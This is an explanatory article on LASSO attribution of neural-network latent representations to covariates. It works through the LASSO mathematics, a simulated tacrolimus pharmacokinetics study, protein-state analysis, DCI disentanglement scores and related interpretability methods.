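# LASSO attribution of latent representations to covariates, and how far it explains a neural network

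## Latent representations, covariates and the LASSO

Some neural networks compress each case they receive, such as a patient's blood tests or a snapshot of a molecule, into a short list of numbers. The network learns how to produce these numbers during training, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. LASSO attribution is a method for interpreting them using variables with a known meaning, such as age or the distance between two atoms. A researcher fits a linear regression that predicts each number from those variables. The LASSO adds a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and the researcher interprets the variables with non-zero coefficients as the ones that account for the number. Published studies have done this in pharmacology, molecular simulation and single-cell biology. How much the result explains about the network depends on what the network computes and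 on what the regression measures.

### Encoders, decoders and the latent representation

The encoder is the part of the network that maps an input to a short list of numbers, called its latent representation. Each number is a latent dimension, written z. An autoencoder joins the encoder to a decoder, which maps the latent representation back to an output the same size as the input. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, define the autoencoder by the reconstruction error that training minimises, which is the squared distance between an input and its decoded version, averaged over the dataset. The latent representation has far fewer dimensions than the input, so the error can be low only if the data have regularities that a few numbers can capture.

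Take a laboratory that measures the concentration of a drug in each patient's blood twice, one hour and eight hours after a dose, and records both values as deviations from the average patient. Suppose the first deviation is usually about double the second. One latent dimension is then nearly enough. An encoder could compute

z = 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂

and a decoder could return the pair (2z, z). A patient with deviations (2, 1) gets z = 1, and the decoder returns (2, 1) with no error. A patient with deviations (3, 1), who departs a little from the usual pattern, gets z = 1.4 and a reconstruction of (2.8, 1.4). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2.

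Both maps in this example are linear, and Bandeira and colleagues point out that the best linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the directions along which data vary most. Encoders in practice have several nonlinear layers and can follow curved structure that PCA misses. But training them in general finds only a local minimum, and minimizing the reconstruction error does not ensure that similar inputs are close together in the latent space. The error does not fix the scale of z either, since doubling the encoder's weights in the example and halving the decoder's leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

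Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which puts some order into the latent space. Its encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The model also specifies a prior, the distribution of z in the absence of any input, which is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Training minimises the sum of two terms. One is the expected reconstruction error over the random draws. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution for a case lies from the prior. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and for Gaussians it has a closed form, which for one latent dimension is

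KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The reconstruction and KL terms trade off against each other. Suppose a VAE encoder gives the (3, 1) patient a mean of 1.4 and a σ of 0.5, with the decoder as before. Randomness in z adds 5σ² to the expected squared error, raising it from 0.2 to 1.45. The KL term is 1.30. Cutting σ to 0.1 lowers the squared error to 0.25 but raises the KL term to 2.79, because −ln σ² grows without limit as σ shrinks. If the decoder's noise variance is 1, the reconstruction term is half the squared error, and the two totals are 2.02 and 2.91. With the decoder fixed, the best choice for this patient is σ² = 1/6 and a mean of 7/6, or about 1.17. The KL term therefore shrinks the mean towards zero, to 5/6 of its original value of 1.4.

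An analyst who regresses a VAE's latent representation on covariates must therefore choose between the mean μ, which is always the same for a given case, and a draw of z, which includes noise with standard deviation σ.

### Two kinds of covariate

A covariate is a named, measured variable proposed as an explanation of the latent representation. An attribution is a claim that a covariate accounts for variation in that representation. The claim's meaning depends on whether the encoder has access to the covariate.

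An encoder-input covariate is one that the encoder receives or that a researcher can compute from what the encoder receives. In the drug example, the one-hour concentration and the sum of the two concentrations are both encoder-input covariates. In molecular simulation, the encoder may receive the positions of atoms. The distance between two atoms is then an encoder-input covariate, even though it is not itself one of the inputs.

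An external covariate describes the case but is not an input to the encoder. For the two-measurement autoencoder above, the patient's age is an external covariate. *Uncovering Population PK Covariates from VAE-Generated Latent Spaces* (Perazzolo, Castellani and Grisan, 2025) uses only external covariates. Its VAE receives only simulated blood-concentration curves of the immunosuppressant tacrolimus, and age, genotype and the other patient characteristics are used only in the LASSO.

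Raising a patient's one-hour concentration by 1 raises z by 0.4, because the encoder's formula includes x₁, but correcting the patient's recorded age leaves z unchanged, because age is not an input. Age may still correlate strongly with z across patients. Older patients might clear the drug more slowly, which would leave more of it in the blood and so change the concentrations the encoder receives. A regression of z on age picks up this indirect link, along with anything else that varies with age.

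Whether a covariate is external depends on the network. If age is appended to the encoder's input, for example, it becomes an encoder-input covariate. Changing a derived covariate also requires choosing which measurement to change. The sum x₁ + x₂ can be increased by 1 by increasing x₁, which raises z by 0.4, or by increasing x₂, which raises z by 0.2.

### The LASSO objective

Tibshirani (1996) proposed and named the LASSO ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, although geophysicists had used the same kind of penalty in the 1980s. Tibshirani wanted a compromise between subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection keeps some variables and drops the rest, which makes the model easy to read, but small changes in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients smoothly and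 is more stable, but it leaves every variable in the model.

His version minimises the squared error of a linear regression subject to a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Most software uses an equivalent form that replaces the limit with a penalty. For n cases and p covariates, with zᵢ the latent value of case i and xᵢⱼ the value of covariate j for that case, scikit-learn's *Lasso*, the implementation in a popular Python library, minimises

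(1/2n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

The number λ is the penalty strength, which scikit-learn calls alpha. At λ = 0 the problem is ordinary least squares. The selected set at a given λ is the set of covariates with non-zero coefficients. When the latent representation has several dimensions, scikit-learn fits them together, but the objective is a sum of separate LASSO problems, one for each dimension, so each dimension has its own selected set.

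Many texts leave out the factor 1/2n, which changes only the scale of λ. A penalty of λ in the formula above corresponds to 2nλ without the factor, so with 10,000 cases the equivalent penalty is 20,000 times as large.

The formulas are simplest when z and every covariate have mean zero, which removes the intercept, and every covariate has variance one. Scaling the covariates to variance one matters because the penalty applies equally to all coefficients, whatever units their covariates are in.

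### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Suppose that the standardised covariates are also uncorrelated with one another. Write cⱼ for the covariance between covariate j and z, that is, cⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼzᵢ. Multiplying out the square, all the cross terms between different covariates vanish, and apart from a constant the objective becomes

Σⱼ (½βⱼ² − cⱼβⱼ + λ|βⱼ|).

Each coefficient now has its own small problem. If βⱼ is positive, the derivative is βⱼ − cⱼ + λ, which is zero at βⱼ = cⱼ − λ. That answer is positive, as assumed, only if cⱼ is greater than λ. By the same argument, a negative solution βⱼ = cⱼ + λ exists only if cⱼ is less than −λ. In between, the minimum is at zero. In one line,

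βⱼ = sign(cⱼ) · max(|cⱼ| − λ, 0).

This is the soft-threshold formula. Without the penalty the coefficient would be cⱼ. The LASSO moves it towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero.

The zeros come from the corner in the absolute-value function. Moving βⱼ slightly away from zero, in the better direction, reduces the squared-error term at a rate of |cⱼ| and increases the penalty at a rate of λ, so βⱼ stays at zero if |cⱼ| is no bigger than λ. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. With a penalty of (λ/2) Σⱼ βⱼ², the same calculation gives βⱼ = cⱼ/(1 + λ). A squared penalty is flat at zero, so a tiny first step barely increases it, and a covariate with any non-zero covariance keeps a non-zero coefficient. The μ² in the VAE's KL term is also a squared penalty, which is why it multiplied the mean by 5/6 earlier instead of setting it to zero.

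Tibshirani also gives a geometric explanation for two coefficients, which holds even when the covariates are correlated. On a plot of β₁ against β₂, combinations with equal squared error form ellipses around the least-squares solution. The limit |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t is a square standing on one corner, and the LASSO solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches it. That point is sometimes a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The ridge limit is a disc, which has no corners.

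### When the first covariate enters

When λ is large enough, every LASSO coefficient is zero. As λ decreases, the first covariate enters the model at a value of λ given by a simple formula, which also holds when the covariates are correlated.

Start from all zeros and move the coefficients a short way in some direction d = (d₁, …, dₚ). Per unit of movement, the objective initially changes by

−Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ + λ Σⱼ |dⱼ|,

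which is at least Σⱼ (λ − |cⱼ|)|dⱼ|. If λ is at least as large as every |cⱼ|, this cannot be negative, so no direction improves on zero. The objective is convex, so a point that no small step improves is a global minimum. If instead some |cⱼ| exceeds λ, moving that one coefficient does improve the fit by more than it costs. Hence the selected set is empty exactly when

λ ≥ λmax = maxⱼ |cⱼ|.

The argument uses only centred data. The documentation for scikit-learn contains a toy fit that checks the arithmetic for a covariate with a variance other than one. The covariate takes the values 0, 1 and 2, the target takes the same values, and λ is 0.1. After centring, the variance and the covariance are both 2/3, so the first covariate enters at λ = 2/3, and at 0.1 the coefficient should be (2/3 − 0.1)/(2/3) = 0.85. The software returns 0.85. (The toy data have a second column identical to the first,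 which gets a coefficient of zero; any split of the 0.85 between the two columns would have done equally well.)

If z and the covariates all have variance one, each cⱼ is a correlation and cannot exceed 1 in absolute value. The default λ in scikit-learn is 1.0, so standardising everything and keeping the default always gives an empty selected set. Since λmax is proportional to the scale of z, and a plain autoencoder leaves that scale arbitrary, the same λ can also be a strong penalty for one network and a weak one for another.

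### A worked example

Here are four patients with three external covariates, each coded +1 or −1: age group (older or younger), a gene variant (present or absent) and dose time (morning or evening). The latent values are invented.

| Patient | Age group | Gene variant | Dose time | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |

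Every column has mean zero, and the covariates have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. The covariance of age group with z is (0.6 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.9. For the gene variant it is (0.6 − 1.2 − 1.4 + 0.4)/4 = −0.4, and for dose time (0.6 − 1.2 + 1.4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.1. Applying the soft-threshold formula to these covariances gives the LASSO coefficients.

| λ | Age group | Gene variant | Dose time | Share of variance in z reproduced |
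|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each column, read downwards, shows that covariate's coefficient path, which is its coefficient as a function of λ. A covariate drops out when λ reaches its absolute covariance, which is 0.1 for dose time, 0.4 for the gene variant and 0.9 for age group. The remaining coefficients are closer to zero than the least-squares ones. At λ = 0.4, age group has a coefficient of 0.5, although least squares on age group alone would give 0.9. The LASSO also distorts the coefficients' relative sizes, because it subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of each. Age group's coefficient is 2.25 times as large as the gene variant's at λ = 0, and 6 times as large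 at λ = 0.3. Ridge regression at λ = 0.3 gives 0.69 for age group, −0.31 for the gene variant and 0.08 for dose time, which preserves the ratios and keeps all three covariates.

The path is less simple when covariates are correlated. The usual algorithm, coordinate descent, then updates one coefficient at a time. For each covariate, it subtracts from z what the other covariates currently predict, computes the covariance of the remainder with that covariate, and applies the soft threshold. It cycles through the covariates until the coefficients stop changing. Suppose two standardised covariates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and covariances of 0.9 and 0.6 with z. At λ = 0.2, starting from zero, the first coefficient becomes 0.7. The second covariate's remaining covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.25, so its coefficient becomes 0.05. After a few more rounds, the coefficients settle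 at about 0.67 and 0.07. If the covariates were uncorrelated, the second coefficient would be 0.4, and the second covariate would enter the path at λ = 0.6 instead of 0.3. The formula for λmax gives only the first entry. Later entries depend on how much of z the covariates already in the model leave unexplained.

Paths need not be monotone either, as Tibshirani notes, so a coefficient can grow for a while as the penalty gets stronger.

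The elastic net is linear regression that penalizes both the absolute values of the coefficients and their squares. In *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, Zou motivates it with cases where the LASSO can give unsatisfactory results, such as when covariates are highly correlated or far outnumber the observations.

### Choosing the penalty strength

The LASSO objective doesn't determine λ, so analysts usually choose it by cross-validation. They divide the cases at random into, say, five groups, fit the LASSO on four of them at each of a range of λ values, and measure the squared prediction error on the fifth. They repeat this with each group left out in turn, average the errors for each λ, pick the λ with the lowest average, and refit on all the cases. Tibshirani used five groups and 15 settings of the penalty. The default path in scikit-learn now covers 100 values of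 λ, from λmax down to a thousandth of it.

Tibshirani applied the LASSO to data from men about to have their prostates removed. The regression predicted the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, from eight clinical measures. He chose the penalty by generalised cross-validation, a faster approximation to cross-validation. At that penalty, three of the eight measures had non-zero coefficients: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles.

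The error curve is often flat near its minimum, so many values of λ predict almost equally well. A common variant, the one-standard-error rule, therefore takes the largest λ whose average error is within one standard error of the minimum, which usually selects fewer covariates. Both rules choose λ by how well the regression predicts z for held-out cases, and the selected covariates are simply those with non-zero coefficients at that λ.

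## How LASSO is used to attribute a latent space to covariates

LASSO attribution starts once training has finished. The analyst runs the encoder on a set of cases and treats the latent values as the outcome of a regression. The steps are:

1. Train the network on its usual objective. External covariates play no part in this.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change.
3. Compute z for every case. With n cases and K latent dimensions, this gives a table with n rows and K columns.
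4. Put the covariates for the same cases in a second table. Turn categories such as ethnicity into columns of zeros and ones, and bring all columns to the same scale.
5. For each latent dimension, fit a LASSO that predicts it from the covariates, and repeat the fit over a range of λ.
6. Read off the selected set at each λ.

Because the network is already frozen, the regression cannot influence what the network learns. In *CVAE–LASSO* (2026), Perazzolo and Grisan call the two stages "decoupled", in contrast to their newer network, which uses the covariates during training.

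The fits produce K coefficients for each covariate at each λ, so a researcher who wants a single list of covariates has to combine them. The simplest rule selects a covariate if its coefficient is nonzero for at least one latent dimension. An irrelevant covariate then has K chances to be selected instead of one.

Since λmax is proportional to the scale of z, using one λ for all dimensions can also treat them very unequally. With standardised covariates, LASSO selects no covariates for a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.05 at any λ of 0.05 or more, even if one covariate predicts that dimension perfectly. VAEs often produce such dimensions because the KL term pulls μ towards zero in dimensions that contribute little to reconstruction.

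### The tacrolimus study

Population pharmacokinetics is the study of why the same dose of a drug produces different blood concentrations in different people. Researchers normally write equations for how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, then add or remove covariates step by step. In May 2025, Perazzolo, Castellani and Grisan proposed finding the covariates with a VAE and a LASSO instead. They tested the idea on simulated patients, for whom they knew the right covariates. Their 2025 conference abstract, *Data-Driven Approach to Covariate Selection in PopPK*, covers the same experiment and has more detail on what happened as λ increased.

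The simulation treats the body as one well-mixed tank. Tacrolimus enters the tank at the same rate constant in every patient and leaves in proportion to its concentration. Two things differ between patients: the clearance CL, which is the volume of fluid that the body frees of the drug per hour, and the volume V of the tank. The authors take the equations for both from an earlier study of tacrolimus:

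CL = 26.2 · G^0.71 · (age/47)^−0.26 · (albumin/4.1)^0.35 · (haemoglobin/125)^−0.29 · exp(η₁)

V = 3726 · exp(η₂).

G is the patient's CYP3A5 genotype, coded 1, 2 or 3. The η terms are normal random draws with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.408 and 0.653. They represent differences between patients that no covariate accounts for. Genotype has the largest effect of the four covariates. Clearance is about 2.2 times as high at G = 3 as at G = 1, whereas it is only 13% lower at age 60 than at age 35, all else being equal. No covariate affects V, so much of the variation in the curves is unrelated to the covariates.

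From these equations the authors generated 10,000 concentration curves, each covering the 48 hours after a single dose. The LASSO could select from nine covariates. Four were in the clearance equation. Sex, weight and ethnicity were decoys that a pharmacologist might expect to matter but that the simulation did not use. The last two were noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The authors describe a separate distribution for each covariate and mention no correlations between them. If there were none, weight carried no more information about the curves than the two noise variables did. That would also make the test easier than one on real patients, in whom haemoglobin is correlated with sex, and weight with both.

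The VAE reconstructed 2,000 new curves with a mean absolute percentage error of 2.26%, so its latent representation kept most of the information in a curve. This error does not measure how much of that information relates to the covariates. The authors then fitted the LASSO to the latent values of the 10,000 training curves at seven values of λ: 1, 0.1, 0.01 and four from 0.008 down to 0.0001. They rescaled the continuous covariates to run from 0 to 1, which leaves them with different variances, so the penalty did not affect them all equally.

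(The formula in the paper omits the factor 1/2n, but the authors used scikit-learn, and their results fit its convention. A λ of 1 in the printed formula would remove almost nothing, whereas they report that λ = 1 removed everything.)

The accounts of what the LASSO selected don't agree. The paper states that genotype, age, haemoglobin and albumin are "consistently retained across different λ values". The conference abstract by Perazzolo and colleagues makes the same claim, followed by a list of all seven λ values, including 1. But two sentences later, it reports that only genotype remained at the highest penalties and that no covariate remained at λ = 1. The later statement is more specific and is what one would expect, since genotype has the largest effect and the LASSO drops every covariate once the penalty is large enough.

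On that reading, the result is much weaker than "consistently retained" suggests. Weight and ethnicity had small non-zero coefficients at some values of λ up to 0.005, and by 0.1 only genotype was left. So the LASSO can have selected exactly the four correct covariates at only a few of the seven λ values. The authors could recognise those values because they knew which covariates the clearance equation contained. An analyst with real patient data would need a rule for choosing λ, such as cross-validation. The paper gives no such rule, but recommends balancing interpretability and sparsity.

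The two noise variables had coefficients of "zero or close to zero" at every λ, according to the abstract. A noise variable with a coefficient close to zero is still selected, because its coefficient is not exactly zero.

Both accounts also omit the number of latent dimensions and whether the regression used the means μ or random draws. They chart a single weight for each covariate at each λ, without explaining how the weights were merged if there were several dimensions. They do not report retraining the VAE from a different random start. The most important omission is the share of variance in z that the covariates explain, because the same four covariates could be selected by a regression that explains 80% of the variance or 5%. Both accounts do report that the decoder could not recover accurate curves from the latent values that the LASSO predicted.

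### Naming the states of a protein

In molecular simulation, researchers have used the LASSO on learned variables for a different purpose. A protein simulation is a long series of snapshots, each with the positions of all the atoms. The protein spends most of its time in a few metastable states, such as folded and unfolded, and rarely moves between them. Neural networks can find a collective variable that separates the states, but the variable doesn't give a physical description of them.

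Novelli, Bonati and colleagues (2022) use a LASSO classifier in *Characterizing metastable states with the help of machine learning*. They start from Deep-TICA, a network whose outputs are the functions of the atomic positions that change most slowly over the simulation. They estimate how often each value s of such an output occurs in the simulation and convert the probability P(s) to a free energy, −k_BT ln P(s), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Each minimum of the free energy is a metastable state. They label the snapshots close to a minimum and leave out those in between.

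The LASSO has to predict these labels from physical descriptors, such as whether two atoms are close enough to form a hydrogen bond. For two states with labels y = +1 and y = −1, it minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢfᵢ)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where fᵢ is the weighted sum of the descriptors for snapshot i. The penalty is the usual one, but the logistic loss replaces the squared error because the outcome is a label. As a result, the selected descriptors account for which state the protein is in. How the learned variable moves within a state, or on the way from one state to another, has no influence on them.

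The chosen λ minimises 100(1 − A) + m, where A is the accuracy on held-out snapshots and m is the number of non-zero weights, so an additional descriptor has to raise the accuracy by more than one percentage point. The paper applies the method to a variant of chignolin, a miniature protein with ten residues (the amino-acid units of the chain), and to bovine pancreatic trypsin inhibitor (BPTI), which has 58. For each protein, one analysis used hydrogen-bond contacts and another used dihedral angles, which describe rotation around chemical bonds.

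| Protein | States compared | Contacts selected (accuracy) | Angles selected (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chignolin | Unfolded and folded | 1 of 318 (99%) | 1 (99%) |
| Chignolin | Folded substates 2.1 and 2.2 | 1 of 318 (96%) | 2 (96%) |
| Chignolin | Folded substates 2.1 and 2.3 | 1 of 318 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| BPTI | States 1 and 2 | 1 of 927 (99%) | 1 (99%) |
| BPTI | Substates 2.1 and 2.2 | 4 of 927 (98%) | 1 (96%) |
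| BPTI | Substates 2.1.1 and 2.1.2 | 1 of 927 (97%) | 1 (98%) |

These models are very small. The one comparison that needed four contacts has a score of 2 + 4 = 6 under the rule for λ, so any one-contact model tried there was at most about 95% accurate.

The contact that separates folded from unfolded chignolin makes physical sense because it joins the two ends of the chain and closes the hairpin. The dihedral angle for the same comparison is harder to interpret. It belongs to the side chain of the third residue, and it differs between the states because a hydrogen bond locks it in place once the protein has folded. Novelli and colleagues call it a byproduct of folding, and warn that the LASSO finds the descriptors that discriminate best without showing why they do. Similarly, the angle that separates states 1 and 2 of BPTI flips when the core of the protein opens, and the opening is the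 larger event. When the authors instead used each residue's exposure to water as the descriptors, the LASSO selected two residues close to the one with the flipping angle. They therefore recommend running the analysis with several kinds of descriptor.

They also repeated the chignolin analysis on a separate simulation, with a newly trained network. The LASSO selected the same three contacts and the same angles, except that in one comparison it selected the side-chain angle of residue 6 instead of that of residue 8.

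In *Advanced simulations with PLUMED* (2024), a later guide to simulation software, Trizio, Rizzi and colleagues describe the direct counterpart of the tacrolimus method. The analyst fits a LASSO to the output of the network itself, with physical descriptors as covariates. They suggest plotting the linear model's output against the network's and decreasing the penalty until the match is qualitatively right. If single descriptors aren't enough, the analyst can add their squares and products. They caution that when several descriptors are correlated, the LASSO will select only one, which may not be the clearest physically.

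Descriptors like these are usually encoder-input covariates, so a poor fit suggests a problem with the form of the model. With external covariates such as age, the fit may also be poor because the covariates lack information needed to explain z. The tacrolimus curves, for example, also vary with η₁ and η₂, so even the best possible function of the nine covariates would leave much of z unexplained.

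### Regression from latents to covariates

Many papers use the LASSO in the opposite direction, to predict each covariate from all the latent dimensions. Eastwood and Williams introduced the best-known version in 2018. Their DCI score (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measures how well a representation keeps known factors apart. *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends the framework, describes the original as using either a LASSO or a random forest, a nonlinear predictor built from many decision trees. The LASSO version is still in use. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, August 2026) computes the scores from absolute LASSO coefficients.

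Let R_kp be the absolute coefficient of latent dimension k in the regression that predicts covariate p. The disentanglement of dimension k is

D_k = 1 − H_k / log P,

where P is the number of covariates and H_k is the entropy of row k of R after dividing the row by its sum. It is 1 if the dimension helps to predict only one covariate and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. The overall score D is a weighted average in which each dimension's weight is its share of the total of R. Completeness C applies the same calculation to the columns, so it is high when each covariate depends on a single latent dimension. Informativeness I is the average share of variance that the regressions explain on held-out data.

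The direction of the regression can reverse the interpretation of a latent dimension. Suppose age and genotype are uncorrelated and both have variance one, and that an encoder has produced z₁ = age + genotype and z₂ = genotype. At λ = 0.1, the LASSO coefficients in the two directions are:

| | Age → z | Genotype → z | z → age | z → genotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = age + genotype | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
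| z₂ = genotype | 0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

Predicting the latents from the covariates correctly shows z₁ as a mixture of age and genotype and z₂ as pure genotype. When the latents predict the covariates, z₁ has a non-zero coefficient only for age, while z₂ has non-zero coefficients for both age and genotype. Although z₂ is uncorrelated with age, it helps predict age because subtracting it from z₁ removes the genotype's contribution. The disentanglement scores are 1 for z₁ and about 0.01 for z₂, and the weighted average D is 0.34.

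These scores also depend heavily on λ. At λ = 1/3 in the same example, the coefficient of z₂ for age reaches zero. Each latent then has a nonzero coefficient for only one covariate, and D and C both rise to 1 even though the encoder has not changed. The only sign of a problem is that the informativeness falls from 0.97 to 0.67. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that the LASSO coefficient strongly affected the DCI scores, so the analysis switched to ordinary linear regression and measured importance by how much the prediction worsened after shuffling a latent dimension.

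A covariate that the encoder ignores completely does not lower D or C either, because its column of R is zero and it has no weight in the averages. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, both scores tend to 1 when a representation captures some of the factors perfectly and omits the rest. Predicting latents from covariates has the opposite limitation. It shows when a covariate does not help predict any dimension, but if the encoder represents something missing from the list of covariates, this shows up only in the unexplained variance and not in the selected set.

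### Sparse probing, sparse autoencoders and LIME

Several other interpretability methods combine sparsity with a neural network. They differ in what they predict and in what they force to be sparse.

| Method | Predicts | From | What is sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO attribution | A latent dimension | Named covariates | Coefficients, for the whole dataset |
| Sparse probing | A named property | Units in a layer of the network | The number of units in use |
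| Sparse autoencoder | All the activations in a layer | Features that it learns | Feature activations, separately for each case |
| LIME | The network's output near one case | Features of that case | Coefficients, for that case only |

Like the DCI approach, sparse probing predicts a named variable from a network's units and produces a list of the units that predict it. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a classifier to detect it from a small number of units. High accuracy with very few units suggests that the network represents the property compactly.

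Sparse autoencoders are easy to confuse with LASSO attribution because many of them use the same penalty. For a vector a of activations in a network, the method looks for a dictionary matrix W and a vector of feature activations f that make

‖a − Wf‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

small on average. If W stayed fixed, finding f would be a LASSO problem for each case, with the columns of W in the role of the covariates. A sparse autoencoder learns W during training and trains an encoder to compute f directly. But the penalty falls on activations, so a feature can be zero for 99% of patients and large for the rest. In LASSO attribution, a zero coefficient removes the covariate for every patient at once. The features of a sparse autoencoder also have no names when training ends, so somebody still has to work out what they stand for.

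LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes one case at a time, makes many altered copies of it, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a sparse linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are more similar to the original. The original version of LIME uses the LASSO to select the features. The coefficients describe how the network responds to changes in its input, at least near that case. LASSO attribution never runs the encoder on an altered input. However, LIME needs features that the analyst can alter in the input, and age is not an input to the tacrolimus VAE.

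Other methods use the decoder. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) includes a technique that varies one latent dimension, holds the others fixed and records how each feature of the decoder's output changes. In the tacrolimus VAE, this would show how z₁ affects the concentration curve. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) criticizes the DCI score for using only the encoder, which means it measures which latents correlate with known factors but not what drives the generated output. The same criticism applies to LASSO attribution.

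Researchers can also name latent dimensions without sparsity. *Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* (2026) labels each of four latent dimensions based on the variables with the largest absolute t-statistics in one representative training run out of 15. One label is "dynamic vital capacity", a measure of lung function. This kind of ranking doesn't exclude any variables, so it always has a top ten, even if the tenth variable is barely related to the dimension.

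### From a selected covariate to an explanation

Perazzolo and colleagues want to know which covariates influence drug concentrations in patients, and they use the VAE to summarise the curves. How it computes z hardly matters for that purpose, as long as z retains the relevant information. A researcher who wants to explain the network makes a different claim, such as "the encoder represents these patients by their genotype and age". To infer this from two non-zero coefficients, the researcher has to make five assumptions.

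1. **The zeros are right.** The covariates with non-zero coefficients are related to the latent dimension, and the ones with zero coefficients add nothing to them. In the tacrolimus study, weight breaks this assumption at low λ, and age breaks it at high λ.

2. **The selection would recur.** A new sample of patients, a slightly different λ or a network trained from another random start would lead to the same covariates. Otherwise the list partly describes one dataset and one training run.

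3. **Single latent dimensions are the right units.** The regressions explain z₁ and z₂ separately. In the example with z₁ = age + genotype and z₂ = genotype, the difference z₁ − z₂ is exactly age, and a decoder could work equally well from that difference and z₂. The selected sets would change even though the network had kept the same information.

4. **The sparse linear model is close to the encoder.** If the selected covariates reproduce only a small part of the variation in z, or do so only for typical patients, they leave most of what the encoder computes unexplained.

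5. **Statistical dependence reflects dependence inside the network.** The regression shows that z and a covariate vary together across cases. An explanation of the network also requires that z varies because of the covariate, or because of something in the input that carries information about it. The side-chain angle in chignolin predicts the folded state almost perfectly, but that doesn't establish that the network used the angle to recognise folding.

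## What a zero or non-zero coefficient shows

Whether a covariate's coefficient is zero depends on λ, which the analyst chose, and on the covariate's covariance with the part of z that the other covariates leave unexplained. The zeros are right only if λ lies above every covariance that arises by chance and below every covariance that is real, and sometimes no such λ exists.

A coefficient can be zero because the covariate has no effect or because the penalty shrank it to zero. In the tacrolimus simulation, sex plays no part in the equations, so its true coefficient is zero. Albumin does affect clearance, but a large enough λ sets its coefficient to zero too. The two zeros look the same in the output, and an analyst can get as many of the second kind as they like by raising λ.

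Statisticians usually call a covariate relevant if it would have a non-zero coefficient in the best linear prediction of z from all the covariates, given unlimited data. This definition can miss nonlinear dependence. If z were high for the youngest and oldest patients and low for those in between, age could have a coefficient of zero even though z depended only on age.

### What the tacrolimus equations predict

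Perazzolo and colleagues do not report the covariances between the covariates and z, but their published equations and distributions are enough to estimate them. The figures below are calculated from these and are not results from the study.

Taking logarithms turns the clearance equation into a sum:

ln CL = constant + 0.71 ln G − 0.26 ln(age) + 0.35 ln(albumin) − 0.29 ln(haemoglobin) + η₁.

If the covariates are independent, the variances of the terms add up. The three genotypes are equally common, so ln G has a variance of 0.206, and the genotype term contributes 0.71² × 0.206 = 0.104. Age has a mean of 45.9 years and a standard deviation of 12.7. The variance of its logarithm is roughly (12.7/45.9)², so age contributes 0.26² × 0.077 = 0.005. Haemoglobin (mean 12.5, standard deviation 2.1) contributes 0.0024 and albumin (4.1 and 0.4) contributes 0.0012. The random effect η₁ contributes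 0.408² = 0.166, more than all the covariates together. (The published formula divides haemoglobin by 125, although the simulated values centre on 12.5. This multiplies every clearance by the same factor and doesn't affect the variances.)

The elimination rate, CL/V, determines how fast the concentration falls. The logarithm of this rate also includes the random effect on volume, which adds 0.653² = 0.426 to the variance, for a total of 0.705. The four covariates together account for only 16% of that total.

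To predict what the LASSO would select, suppose further that one latent dimension, z, has variance one and is linear in the log elimination rate, and that genotype is a single column with the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The authors used min–max scaling to make the continuous covariates run from 0 to 1. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution typically span about 7.7 standard deviations, so age, haemoglobin and albumin each have a standard deviation of about 0.13 after scaling, compared with 0.41 for genotype. If the covariates are uncorrelated, each one drops out when λ reaches its covariance with z.

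| Covariate | Share of variance in log clearance | Share of variance in log elimination rate | Drops out at λ, min–max scaling | Drops out at λ, variance-one scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | 37% | 15% | 0.155 | 0.38 |
| Age | 2% | 0.7% | 0.011 | 0.086 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.0075 | 0.058 |
| Albumin | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0053 | 0.041 |
| Random effects | 60% | 84% | – | – |
| Noise variable (typical chance value) | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

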